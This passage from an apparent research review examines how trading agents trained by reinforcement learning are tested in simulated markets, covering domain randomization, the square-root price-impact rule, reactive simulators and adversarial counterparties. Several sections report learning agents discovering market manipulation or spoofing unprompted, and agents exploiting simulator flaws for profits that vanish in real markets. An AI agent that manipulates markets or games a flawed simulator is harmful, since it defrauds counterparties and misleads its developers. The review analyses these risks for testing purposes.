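Yang and Xu's method beat the earlier adversarial method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. Its adversary also controls the clustering and the price impact, and its agent was the only one in the comparison with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of the order of recent events. The results therefore don't show whether the memory or the stronger adversary produced the gain. Testing a randomly trained agent with the same memory would have separated the two effects, and the analysis by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect that such an agent would do well.

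The agents also seem to have had too little training. The one trained in the fixed market came last even when tested in that same market, with average wealth of 15.0 against 27.0 for the new method. With the same market parameters, Spooner and Savani's agents earned 59 to 67, and the simple formula gives about 69 for a constant quote of 0.667 on each side. Yang and Xu trained their agents for 800,000 steps, or about 4,000 episodes of 200 steps, while Spooner and Savani used a million episodes. Because Yang and Xu's agents earn less than half of what is available, their ranking may change with longer training.

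### A blockchain market and recorded Nasdaq orders

Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *SAiFE-gym*, tried domain randomization in a different kind of market, a simulated automated market maker on a blockchain. Traders exchange two assets with a shared pool at a price set by a formula. The agent deposits assets in the pool and chooses the price range in which traders can use them. It earns fees while the price stays in that range and pays a fixed cost to move its deposit.

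One agent trained with volatility drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 0.05 and the base rate of order arrivals drawn uniformly from 300 to 600. A second agent trained only at the midpoint, with volatility of 0.03 and 450 arrivals. The test compared both agents and a simple rule that regularly re-centred the deposit, at 20 combinations of volatility and arrival rate. Nine combinations were inside the first agent's training ranges and eleven were outside, with volatility up to 0.06 and arrivals from 250 to 800.

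This test design is sensible because it separates familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. But Chionas and colleagues present the scores only in a figure and don't state in the text whether randomization helped. The experiment used no market data, and the randomized agent had no memory with which to infer the hidden parameters. The researchers suggest a policy with memory as an alternative.

Tran and Yu (2026) ran the largest test on real data in *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*. They replayed every order from sample days on Nasdaq and trained agents to buy or sell a given number of shares by a deadline. At each of ten decision times, the agent could wait in the queue at the best price or pay the spread to trade at once. They trained the agents on 954 stocks from 2019, and the tests included 1,964 other stocks from 2020–21.

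Agents trained on many stocks transferred well to unfamiliar ones. Their cost was within 0.015 spreads per share of that of an agent that had also trained on the stock being traded. Tran and Yu warn that this comparison is weak evidence, because that stock made up only about one two-thousandth of the other agent's training data and could hardly have influenced it. Stronger evidence is that an agent trained only on that stock did no better than the agents that had never trained on it.

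In a first test on validation days, domain randomization brought no further improvement, possibly because 954 real stocks already supplied the variety that random parameters are meant to create. None of the tested ways of describing the market allowed a policy to cope with spreads unlike those in its training data. For a developer with plenty of recordings, the main reason to use random parameters is therefore to cover conditions that the recordings lack, and this experiment gives no evidence that they help there.

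### Choosing the ranges

Spooner and Savani varied A and k by 25% either way. That may be reasonable for ordinary days, but the Flash Crash scenario described earlier starts with 60% of the usual buy orders missing. Widening the ranges to cover such days sacrifices revenue. In the small calculation, if k can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5, the quote with the best worst-case revenue falls to 0.4, which gives up 10.5% of the available revenue at k = 1.5 and 55% at k = 0.5. The quote with the best average revenue, 0.805, gives up only 1.9% at k = 1.5, but over the whole range it earns 9.6% less than an agent that knew k, compared with 1.1% less over the original range. Wide ranges therefore make adversarial training more cautious and memory more valuable.

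Developers often set ranges by trial and error. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) point out that when a transfer fails, it is rarely clear which range caused the failure. They also show that sampling uniformly from a range can waste training time. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the engine's strength varied from 8 to 20, and weaker engines made the task harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 performed better across the full range than one trained on the full range.

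The method finds the difficult settings automatically. One program learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour in a randomized environment from its behaviour in a reference environment, and another learns to choose settings that make the two easy to distinguish. In experiments in simulation and on real robots, policies trained this way were more consistent than policies trained on settings drawn uniformly at random.

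The method needs some care in a market, because success in a hard setting may not carry over to an easier one. The quote that is best at k = 1.875 loses 10.5% of revenue in the easier market, whereas a pilot who can land with a weak engine can usually land with a strong one. A difference in behaviour also isn't always a weakness. A market maker should behave differently when the order book is thin, so the method could keep choosing markets that the agent already handles well. A trading version could instead look for settings where the agent earns much less than a specialist trained for them.

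Other adaptive methods use data from the real system. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes running a policy for a few real interactions, using the resulting data to find the best simulator settings, and then retraining. A trading firm could do this with small live orders, or more cheaply with recorded data. But a quiet month contains little information about a crisis, and a firm that fitted its ranges to that month would remove from training the conditions it most needs to prepare for. Each retraining also produces a new agent, which may need testing again under the EU guidance on material changes. A reasonable compromise would be to fit part of the distribution to recent data and reserve a fixed share of episodes for stressed markets.

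### Missing mechanisms and live trading

Widening the parameter ranges can't add market behavior that the simulator lacks. In Spooner and Savani's model, the agent's trades never move the price, whatever the values of b, A and k, so training gives the agent no reason to split a large order, however many of these markets it includes. Randomizing the parameters also can't show whether the agent would learn spoofing, because that requires simulated traders who react to false orders.

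A model may include a mechanism without reproducing the danger its name suggests. In Yang and Xu's model, clustered orders raise the total number of trades. All four agents earned more with clustering than in the standard market, and their worst outcomes also improved. In a real market, bursts of orders can come from traders who know something the market maker doesn't, or from a large seller like the one in the Flash Crash. Varying the strength of the clustering doesn't make the model's orders any better informed.

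A developer could randomize over several simulators with different mechanisms, for example one where other market makers withdraw and another where they don't. This would probably improve robustness more than widening the parameter ranges in a single simulator, though it covers only the mechanisms the developer thought to include. Randomizing parameters doesn't solve the separate problems of modeling price impact and training against opponents who pursue their own profit.

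No published study appears to have shown that domain randomization improves a trading agent's results in live trading. None of the trading studies above describes sending an order to a real exchange. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019) claim that a policy trained in a simulated market "can be transferred back into the real market". However, they trained it in a model learned from historical data and do not attribute the transfer to random parameters, and their summary mentions no live orders.

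Tran and Yu came closer in one respect, because they fixed their policies before the last ten test days on a second exchange took place and so could not have adjusted the policies to the results. But those tests still replayed recorded orders.

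## What changes when the agent's own orders move the simulated market?

Historical replay becomes unrealistic once the agent under test acts differently from the original driver or trader, so developers of automated vehicles simulate road users that react. A trading simulator also needs a market that reacts to the agent. These reactions matter more in trading because they determine the price the agent pays or receives, so if they are wrong, the agent's reward is wrong too.

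### Reactive road users

Waymo has run a public competition for simulated road users since 2023. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which introduced the competition, requires these road users to respond to arbitrary behaviour of the automated vehicle. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 different eight-second continuations for every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene (Waymo, *Sim Agents*).

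Only one continuation actually happened, so Waymo estimates its probability from the 32 simulated ones. It does this for features such as speed, collisions, distance to the nearest object and running red lights, then takes a weighted average. Even a perfect simulator would not get the maximum score. If drivers at a junction turn left half the time, for example, it would assign a left turn a probability of only 50%.

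Entrants must also keep the model of the automated vehicle separate from the model of other road users, so that a developer could later insert new driving software. But the scoring uses the recorded drive, with the entrant's own imitation of the original car. A high score is therefore good evidence that other road users behave realistically around a car that drives much as the original did, and weaker evidence of how they would react to an unusual manoeuvre.

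Scores on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge have levelled off. Wizwand's results page, *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, ranks SMART-R1 first with 78.58, from September 2025. The best entry it lists from January 2026 has 78.51, and all 14 entries are within 1.6 points of the top. The same site's overview, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, shows 78.65 on the latest leaderboard without naming the method. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023) reported 0.4697, but Waymo has since changed the metric, so the figures aren't comparable. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open.

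### The square-root rule

When an agent buys Q shares, the market's reaction to its order affects the average price it pays. If the simulator gets that average wrong by one cent, the reward is wrong by Q cents. In a driving simulator, a van behind the car under test may brake slightly too hard and leave the wrong gap, but the car will usually finish its journey with much the same score.

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, called child orders, and spread them over minutes or hours. A widely used rule for the resulting price change is

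impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V),

where σ is the daily volatility of the price, Q is the size of the whole order, V is the daily trading volume and Y is a constant, typically not far from 1. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 0.2%, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An order for 10% of daily volume moves it by about 63 basis points. A replay of recorded prices shows no movement in either case.

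The agent doesn't pay the full impact on every share, because the first child orders trade before the price has moved much. If the price follows the rule throughout the purchase, the average cost is two thirds of the final impact, or about 13 basis points for the smaller order and 42 for the larger one.

*Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) reviews the evidence against the rule long favoured in economic theory, that impact is proportional to order size. Earlier researchers estimated the power of Q at 0.6 from 29,509 large orders handled by Citigroup between 2001 and 2003, and at 0.47 from nearly seven million orders in US shares between 2007 and 2009. Both estimates are close to the 0.5 of a square-root law and well below the 1 of a proportional rule.

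These studies need so many orders because the price also moves for other reasons. If an order takes a whole day to execute and the price moves by about 200 basis points a day anyway, estimating an average impact of 20 basis points to within 10% requires about 10,000 orders, and few firms have that many of their own.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact in a U.S. Large-Cap Equity* (2026) tries to do without private records. It reconstructs large orders in Apple shares from the anonymous order book feed and again finds a power of one half. The result held over a 158-day period outside the original sample. The shape of the rule therefore looks solid, but the constant Y could be wrong by a factor of two, since the estimate is about 0.7, or about 0.34 after a correction for errors in the reconstruction.

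Researchers also disagree about the cause, which affects how far the rule applies to a new agent. Large orders often come from traders with good reasons to expect a price change, so part of the measured movement might have happened without the orders. If that part is large, an agent that trades without such reasons would move the price less than the rule predicts. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence that the effect is mostly mechanical, using Tokyo data that identify the trader behind each order. In these data, the impact of a single child order grows with the square root of its own size and then fades with the square root of time.

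Those two facts are enough to produce the rule for the whole order. Suppose a trader sends N child orders of size q, and the k-th most recent one still contributes 1/√k of its original impact. The total is then proportional to

√q × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 2 × √q × √N = 2 × √Q,

because Q = N × q. With 100 child orders the price moves about 19 times as far as with one, instead of 100 times. The debate about causes isn't over, and *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) takes up one recent explanation. A developer can use the rule without settling it, but should probably treat Y as uncertain for an agent whose reasons for trading differ from those of the traders in the data.

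### What an error in the impact costs

Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.2%. The share trades $1 billion a day with a volatility of 2%, and the true Y is 1. For simplicity, the agent's own impact has faded by the time the rise arrives, and selling costs nothing. A larger purchase earns the 0.2% on more shares but costs more per share, and the profit is highest when

Q / V = (0.2% / (Y × σ))².

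The agent learns this size from the simulator, so it uses the simulator's Y. The table shows what follows.

| Y in the simulator | Order the agent learns | Profit in the simulator | Profit in the real market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $1,667 | $3,333 |
| 1 | $10 million | $6,667 | $6,667 |
| 0.67 | $22.5 million | $15,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $40 million | $26,667 | −$26,667 |

If the simulator assumes half the true impact, the agent trades four times as much as it should and loses exactly the amount it earned in simulation. If the simulator assumes twice the true impact, the agent trades too little and gives up half of the available profit. In a replay of recorded prices, Y is zero, and the agent buys as much as its limits allow. A developer who has to guess Y is therefore much safer guessing high. The two estimates of Y for Apple are about as far apart as the values in the second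 and fourth rows.

### Replay compared with simulated traders

Some replays are better than a fixed price path. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, mostly at J.P. Morgan, compared a replay of individual orders with a market of simulated traders. They ran both on one platform, ABIDES, and measured how a single large order affected the price in each.

The replay used one hour of recorded orders, with 86,615 events. At 100 moments, five seconds apart, the test agent bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price, and in another 100 runs it sold. Its orders removed shares from the book, so the price jumped at once. The price then drifted back towards its recorded path as the recorded traders' original orders kept arriving and gradually refilled the book. The effects of larger orders took longer to fade. The price recovered fully after sales,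 but after purchases it was still returning when the main measurement ended a minute later.

Balch and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who bought or sold at random, at prices based on their own noisy estimates of the share's value. The test agent bought every share on offer within 1% of the best price. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, and treated the difference as the order's impact. After the order, the price moved to a new level and stayed there.

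This looks more like a real market, where part of an order's impact tends to last, but the reasons were specific to the model. The simulated traders valued an extra share less the more they already held, so the large order changed what they were willing to pay. Some would also accept the current price to trade at once, which helped keep the price at its new level. None of them considered that the buyer might know something they didn't. The two experiments also used orders of different sizes, so the heights of the two price jumps can't be compared.

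Balch and colleagues did not claim that either method was certainly better. Neither can be checked directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in a real market without the order. A later review, *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024), warns of the pitfalls of testing only on historical data and of the bias that an unrealistic simulator introduces. That bias is common, since many simulated markets fail to reproduce basic statistics of real ones (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, *Get Real*, 2019).

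### Giving the order book a memory

A third approach models the flow of orders without modeling individual traders. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) estimated the probabilities of new orders, cancellations and trades, given the order book's spread and the imbalance between the shares waiting at the best buying and selling prices. They used two years of data on four US stocks that trade at around $30.

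On its own, this model gets impact wrong. A large order pushes the price in proportion to its size, and the price then stays at its peak, since nothing in the model depends on past trades. Noble and colleagues therefore added a running total of recent buying and selling,

φ(t) = Σ G(t − tₖ) × εₖ × √Vₖ, with G(s) = (1 + s/50)^(−3/2),

where εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, Vₖ is the size of the trade, and s is its age in seconds. A trade keeps 35% of its weight after 50 seconds and about 5% after five minutes. When φ is positive, the model multiplies the likelihood of sales by exp(0.036 × φ), so a φ of 19 roughly doubles it. When φ is negative, the model does the same for purchases. The test agent's own trades count towards the total like anyone else's.

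With this addition, the average price over 500,000 simulated large orders rose more and more slowly during the order and partly fell back afterwards. That is the right pattern, but it doesn't confirm the model, because Noble and colleagues chose the value 0.036 to fit a theoretical curve with that pattern. In that curve, 41% of the peak impact remains ten minutes after a ten-minute order and 21% remains by the end of the hour. The curve's peak is set to 1, so it describes the shape of the response but not how many basis points the price moves. Noble and colleagues recommend that firms with records of their own large orders fit the model to those instead.

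They then tested two trading strategies in the simulator. One traded on an artificial forecast of the price. Without impact, its profit rose steadily with the position it was allowed to hold, but with impact, the profit levelled off or fell. The other, a high-frequency strategy, traded on the imbalance in the book. When its own trades left no trace in φ, it looked more profitable than when they did, and the gap widened as its position limit rose. A firm that ignored its own impact would thus be misled most about its most aggressive settings. (The high-frequency strategy also missed trades whenever another event arrived within the exchange's round trip of about 29 microseconds, on the assumption that competitors were reacting to the same signal.)

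The design suits ordinary days. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that the basic model produces too few large price moves and describes average conditions. The added memory also stabilises the market, because heavy selling always makes purchases more likely. The opposite happened in the Flash Crash, when liquidity providers withdrew while the large seller kept selling. An agent that dumps its position in a falling market could look harmless in this simulator, so the crash scenario needs a different simulator.

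### Learning the response from price data

In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Zhang and Yu tried to learn the market's response without order data. They used minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. They split the history into rising, falling and mixed periods and trained ten agents on different periods. Each agent learned to imitate an "expert" that bought before the price rose and sold before it fell. Another network then learned to predict the next price change from the ten agents' actions. Zhang and Yu trained the final agent in this simulated market, adding its actions to those of the other ten.

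The agent was tested on 12 periods of historical data and compared with an agent trained by reinforcement learning without the simulator, an agent that imitated the expert, and a buy-and-hold strategy.

| Average over 12 tests | Trained in the simulator | Buy and hold | Trained without the simulator | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.97% | −0.64% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% | 2.98% |
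| Sharpe ratio | 0.00077 | −0.00063 | −0.00063 | 0.00438 |

The agent lost less in falling markets (6.6%, against 14.2% for buying and holding) and earned less in rising ones (12.2%, against 18.6%). Much of this could come from investing less. An investor who kept 55% of his money in the fund would have had about the same largest fall as the agent, losing roughly 8% in falling markets and gaining 10% in rising ones. The agent did somewhat better, but 12 periods are too few to say much about the difference. Zhang and Yu also claim that the agent has the best risk-adjusted returns, but in their own averages the imitation agent has the higher Sharpe ratio.

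The simulator may not contain market impact at all. The experts bought before price rises because the researchers had looked ahead in the data, so the network could learn that purchases come before rises even though no purchase caused one. If so, an order from the final agent moves the simulated price because the experts' orders predicted price changes in the training data. Zhang and Yu don't compare the size of this movement with the square-root rule or with any measured impact. Since the final tests ran on historical prices, they could not show whether the agent had learned to allow for its own effect on a real market.

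### When misconduct can appear

The market's response to an agent's orders also determines whether the agent can discover manipulation. Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) tested this in a market of 900 simulated traders who set their prices partly by an underlying value, partly by recent price trends and partly at random. The learning agent was a fixed list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Over 1,500 generations, a genetic algorithm kept the most profitable lists, then recombined and altered them, which took 15 million simulated markets.

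Mizuta gave the agent no trading strategy and no instruction to manipulate. When the agent's trades moved the price, the most profitable list amplified the price swings, drew in the trend-followers and profited at their expense. Mizuta regards this as market manipulation. When he fixed the prices in advance, as in a backtest, the best list mainly bought shares while they were below their underlying value. The agent could not have gained merely by inflating the price of shares it still held at the end, because Mizuta counted those at their underlying value.

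The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it, but not how often. Mizuta ran the procedure only once, and all the simulated markets used the same random numbers, so the winning list fitted one sequence of events and might fail in any other. The result also depends on the trend-followers, because without them the agent would have had far less reason to push the price.

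Another kind of manipulation does not depend on trend-followers. Some contracts pay according to a benchmark that a third party calculates from market trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022) simulates a trader who holds such a contract, among traders who use simple random strategies and have no interest in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a simple strategy or one learned by deep reinforcement learning. It did worse in the market but gained significantly more on its contract. Whoever held the other side of such contracts would lose. A test that recorded only trading profit would have made this agent look incompetent, so the simulator has to include everything the agent's owner stands to gain from a change in price.

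Spoofing depends on another kind of response, from traders who look at the order book. In Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, false orders can mislead only the simulated traders who use the book to predict prices, while the others ignore it. The model by Noble and colleagues has no individual traders, but its trades depend on the imbalance in the book, so false orders could in principle affect it. Trading agents may learn to spoof in practice. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) gives conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, and reports that market conditions on Nasdaq favour this.

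An agent trained on replay can't learn to manipulate the market through price impact, as Mizuta points out, but it also can't learn to keep its orders small. An agent trained in a reactive simulator learns that its orders move the price, and it can use that knowledge to manipulate the market or to limit its impact. One option is to train on replay with an added charge for impact, which teaches the agent to limit its orders without rewarding it for moving the price, and to keep the reactive simulator for testing. An agent that keeps learning in the live market could still learn to manipulate prices there.

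### Profits that exist only in the simulator

A simulator hides manipulation if its prices respond too little to the agent's orders, and can reward conduct that would lose money in reality if they respond in the wrong way. Suppose a developer applies the square-root rule to each order separately and makes the effect permanent, so that an order for q shares moves the price by √q cents. Buying 100 shares one at a time then raises the price by a dollar, and the agent pays an average of about 50 cents above the starting price. Selling all 100 in a single order lowers the price by only 10 cents, and the agent receives an average of about 93 cents above the starting price. It makes about 43 cents a share from the price rule alone, without any information about the company.

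The simulator is faulty because it leaves out the decay of each order's effect on the price. If the effect fades as in the Tokyo data, the price rises by only about 19 cents during the purchase, and nearly all the profit disappears even before the agent pays the spread. An agent trained in the faulty simulator would lose money in a real market and move prices as it did.

A developer can look for such errors by running simple cycles of buying and selling that use no forecast, and checking whether any earn money on average. But a profitable cycle isn't always an error. In Mizuta's market the profit came from trend-followers, which real markets also have. A developer who adjusts the simulator until every cycle loses money may remove the behaviour that would have exposed a manipulative agent. It is better to trace the profit to the rule that produces it and check whether real traders follow that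 rule.

### What varying the impact can repair

In the example with the $10 million order, applying domain randomization to the uncertain Y does not change the order learned by an agent that maximises its average profit. If Y varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the average cost of any order is the same as with Y fixed at 1, because cost is proportional to Y. The agent still learns the $10 million order, which only breaks even if the true Y is 1.5. Training for the worst case would reduce the order to about $4.4 million, which earns about $3,000 when Y is 1.5 and $4,900 when it is 1.

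Memory is less useful here than it would be for a market maker inferring hidden parameters from its trades. One large order contains very little information about Y, so the agent would need a long history of such orders.

Varying the speed of decay is more promising. A strategy that earns money only because the simulated price recovers after exactly 50 seconds will do badly when the recovery takes 20 seconds in some runs and 200 in others. Randomization should remove many exploits that depend on an exact setting like this.

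Randomization still can't add a response that the simulator lacks. In the model by Noble and colleagues, heavy selling attracts buyers however a developer varies the two constants. Training in several simulators with different kinds of trader would help. But if some markets have trend-followers and others don't, an agent with a memory could learn to tell which kind it is in and manipulate only where that is profitable. Its average profit would look excellent, so the tester would have to examine its conduct separately, for example by running each market with and without the agent, as Mizuta did, and checking how much larger the price swings become when it is present.

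## What changes when counterparties adapt to the agent?

A trading agent may learn to exploit the traders in its simulator, and real traders may learn to exploit it after release. Suppose the agent is a market maker that bids 100 and offers at 101, in price steps, and lowers both quotes by three steps whenever it holds more than 1,000 contracts. When it holds exactly 1,000, a trader can sell it one more at 100. The agent drops its quotes to 97 and 98, and the trader buys the contract back at 98. The agent then holds 1,000 again and raises its quotes, so the trader can repeat the cycle and earn two steps each time.

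The agent's rule is a reasonable way to limit inventory, and an agent using it could pass thousands of scenario tests. Ordinary buyers and sellers would set off the cycle only by accident. Historical records can't show the problem either, because nobody could have looked for a weakness in an agent that wasn't trading yet.

### Fixed rules, adversaries and profit-seekers

Most simulated traders follow a fixed rule. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a market of 1,000 slower traders and ten high-frequency traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. A spoofing agent harmed the high-frequency traders, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit. Real traders who kept losing money this way would probably start to ignore such orders, but the simulated ones could not, so the experiment measures the harm before anyone adapts.

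An adversary instead tries to make the agent do badly, as in the adversarial training described earlier, where a second program chose the market's parameters. Such an adversary can be too harsh, because it will give up two dollars to cost the agent one, which no real trader would do for long. It can also be too mild if it controls only the price trend and the arrival of orders, because it then can't carry out the trading cycle above.

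A profit-seeking opponent learns whatever strategy earns it money, whether or not that hurts the agent. It is the only one of the three opponents that represents the market after deployment, because real counterparties keep the strategies that make money and drop the rest. A realistic test also needs some traders who never adapt, such as a pension fund that rebalances every quarter, because they supply most of a market maker's income.

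In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated from past data could not be relied on to predict the effects of new policies. People had behaved as they did partly because of the old policies, and a new policy would change their behaviour. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. In the standard example, past data suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, but once people expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit fades.

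*ADAGE* (2025) applies the critique to simulations whose participants follow fixed rules, and proposes participants who learn new rules as their environment changes. For a trading test, that change is the release of the agent. Learning participants reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the developer still decides what they can observe, which actions they can take and how they learn.

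### How long does a pass remain valid?

Consider a market maker that earns 1 tick (one price step) on each ordinary trade and loses 3 ticks on each trade with someone who predicts its quotes. All the numbers in this example are invented. If predictors account for a share p of its trades, its average profit is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p.

The agent earns 0.80 ticks a trade and passes the test at the predictors' current share of 5%. It breaks even when their share reaches 25% and loses 0.60 ticks a trade at 40%. The predictors gain what the agent loses, and their profits attract more predictors. The table assumes that the agent makes 10,000 trades a week and that the predictors' share grows by half each week.

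| Week | Predictors' share | Profit per trade (ticks) | Total profit so far (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.70 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 16.9% | 0.33 | 23,750 |
| 5 | 25.3% | −0.01 | 23,625 |
| 6 | 38.0% | −0.52 | 18,438 |
| 7 | 57.0% | −1.28 | 5,656 |

A test at today's share describes only the first days. By the eighth week the agent has lost everything it earned.

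The growth must eventually slow because the predictors compete for the same opportunities. With 9,500 ordinary trades a week, the agent can stay profitable with up to about 3,170 losing ones. If its quotes are predictable 2,000 times a week, and each occasion allows one trade, the predictors' share can't rise above about 17% and the agent stays profitable. If they are predictable 5,000 times a week, it will probably fail. A tester should therefore try to count the opportunities the agent offers, because that number is a better guide than how many people have already found them.

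### Do people exploit cautious cars?

The same worry exists in driving. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises a model, published in a 2018 journal issue, based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car will reliably stop if it has enough distance, so pedestrians can step out whenever they like, and the cars make slow progress in dense city centres. The paper adds that automated cars might cut in front of one another for the same reason.

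Later field evidence supports this prediction only in part. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Among cars travelling at similar speeds, the difference was still 1.74 metres.

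That looks like exploitation, but there are other explanations. Waymo cars keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which changes the room other drivers have to merge. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers may have noticed that the cars brake reliably. Gaps below five metres were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9.1%, against 14.4%). The car cutting in was typically about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was already widening. The measurements also need checking. The paper gives a median minimum distance of 12.10 metres over the whole manoeuvre, but a minimum can't exceed the gap at any moment within it.

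Interviews have also found mixed reactions to driverless cars. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025) interviewed residents of American cities with driverless cars for *It's just another car driving*. The residents' most common responses included being more careful around the cars and letting them pass, but some road users cut them off or crossed recklessly in front of them. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) thought cautious driving made robotaxis easy to cut off.

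People's beliefs about an automated car seem to matter a good deal to how they behave around it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no change in drivers' overtaking when the oncoming car was automated, and notes that the studies which did find shorter gaps had told participants how the car would behave. Such beliefs can change quickly. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road used by robotaxis. Their trust in the cars rose, and trust was higher among people who reported being less inclined to yield. A pedestrian who plans to step out in front of a car needs to trust it, although trust alone doesn't show that people will exploit the cars.

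Car developers can respond by making the car less predictable or less polite. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a vehicle that chose at random between slowing down and carrying on, with probabilities taken from a game-theoretic model. Twenty-seven pedestrians each made 20 crossings, and they won 57% of the contested encounters. That percentage doesn't measure how people would behave on a street, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make contests close and the vehicle travelled at only 0.2 metres per second. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when a collision was treated as equivalent to just three seconds of delay. On real roads, Waymo has moved towards "confidently assertive" driving in San Francisco, according to *Robotaxi hooligans* in Insurance Business.

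Road users do adapt, but their incentive is small. A driver who cuts in gains a few seconds and risks a crash. On an E-mini contract, a tick is worth $12.50, so a trader who takes three ticks from a market maker 2,000 times a week earns $75,000. Traders can also find what works faster than drivers, who mostly learn from their own encounters and from what other people tell them. A trader's program can try thousands of small orders at little cost and copy whatever works to other markets the same day.

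Trading agents have an advantage over self-driving cars in being harder to recognise. A robotaxi's sensors give it away to anyone, but the public order book usually doesn't identify who sent an order. Other traders have to recognise the agent by its habits, which is harder if those habits vary or many traders share them. But predicting the agent's quotes is generally legal, and the risk of a collision doesn't restrain traders as it does drivers around a robotaxi.

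### Training an opponent against the frozen agent

A developer can look for profitable weaknesses before real traders do. In game theory, a best response is the strategy that earns a participant the most, given what the others do. To approximate one, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the agent under test, so that it can't learn during the search.
2. Add a new trader to the reactive simulator and let a learning program control it. It should see what a real competitor would see, which is the public order book and its own trades, and its reward should be its own profit after fees.
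3. Train it until its profit stops rising.
4. Run the market with new random seeds, with and without this opponent, and measure how much the agent loses because of it.

The developer should also train a similar opponent in a market without the agent. If that opponent earns just as much there, it is probably taking money from the other simulated traders, so its profit isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent.

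A profitable exploit is useful evidence even if the simulator is imperfect, because the developer can inspect the trades and judge whether they would work on a real exchange. Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence. If an opponent tries random orders against the market maker at the start of this section, the agent may rarely reach 1,000 contracts, and the opponent may never learn that its own sale led to the lower quotes. Its profit is only a lower bound on what a better opponent could earn.

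To check the search, the developer could add a known flaw, the 1,000-contract rule, to a copy of the agent and see whether the search finds the cycle. If it doesn't, finding no flaw in the real agent is weak evidence that it has none. Repeating the search with different algorithms and starting points would also help, as would paying outside traders to attack the agent in the simulator.

### From one best response to an equilibrium

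Once the developer repairs the weakness, opponents will look for another one. The repair may also cost money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many traders would otherwise exploit the flaw. Empirical game-theoretic analysis addresses this by simulating many combinations of strategies and working out which strategies could persist together. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of the method's use, including auctions, markets and computer security. The method suits situations too complicated for anyone to write down the payoffs by hand.

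The analyst chooses a list of strategies for each kind of participant, simulates the combinations and records the average profits in a table. Suppose the market maker can either quote predictably or vary the timing of its quotes and lose some ordinary business. Its counterparties can trade normally or pay 1 tick per trade for research to predict its quotes. The profits below, in ticks per trade, are again invented, with a normal trader's result set to zero.

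| | Counterparty trades normally | Counterparty predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable quotes | Market maker 1, counterparty 0 | Market maker −3, counterparty 2 |
| Varied quotes | Market maker 0.6, counterparty 0 | Market maker 0.6, counterparty −1 |

The analyst then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which nobody can gain by switching to another strategy on the list. Here, that happens when 10% of trades are with predictors and the market maker quotes predictably a third of the time. Predictable quotes then earn 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as varied ones, and predicting earns 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, the same as trading normally.

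With predictors at today's 5% share, a conventional test would favour predictable quotes, which earn 0.80 against 0.60. But predictors would make money at that level, so their share would grow, and a developer who chose predictable quotes because of the test would lose the advantage once predictors reached 10%.

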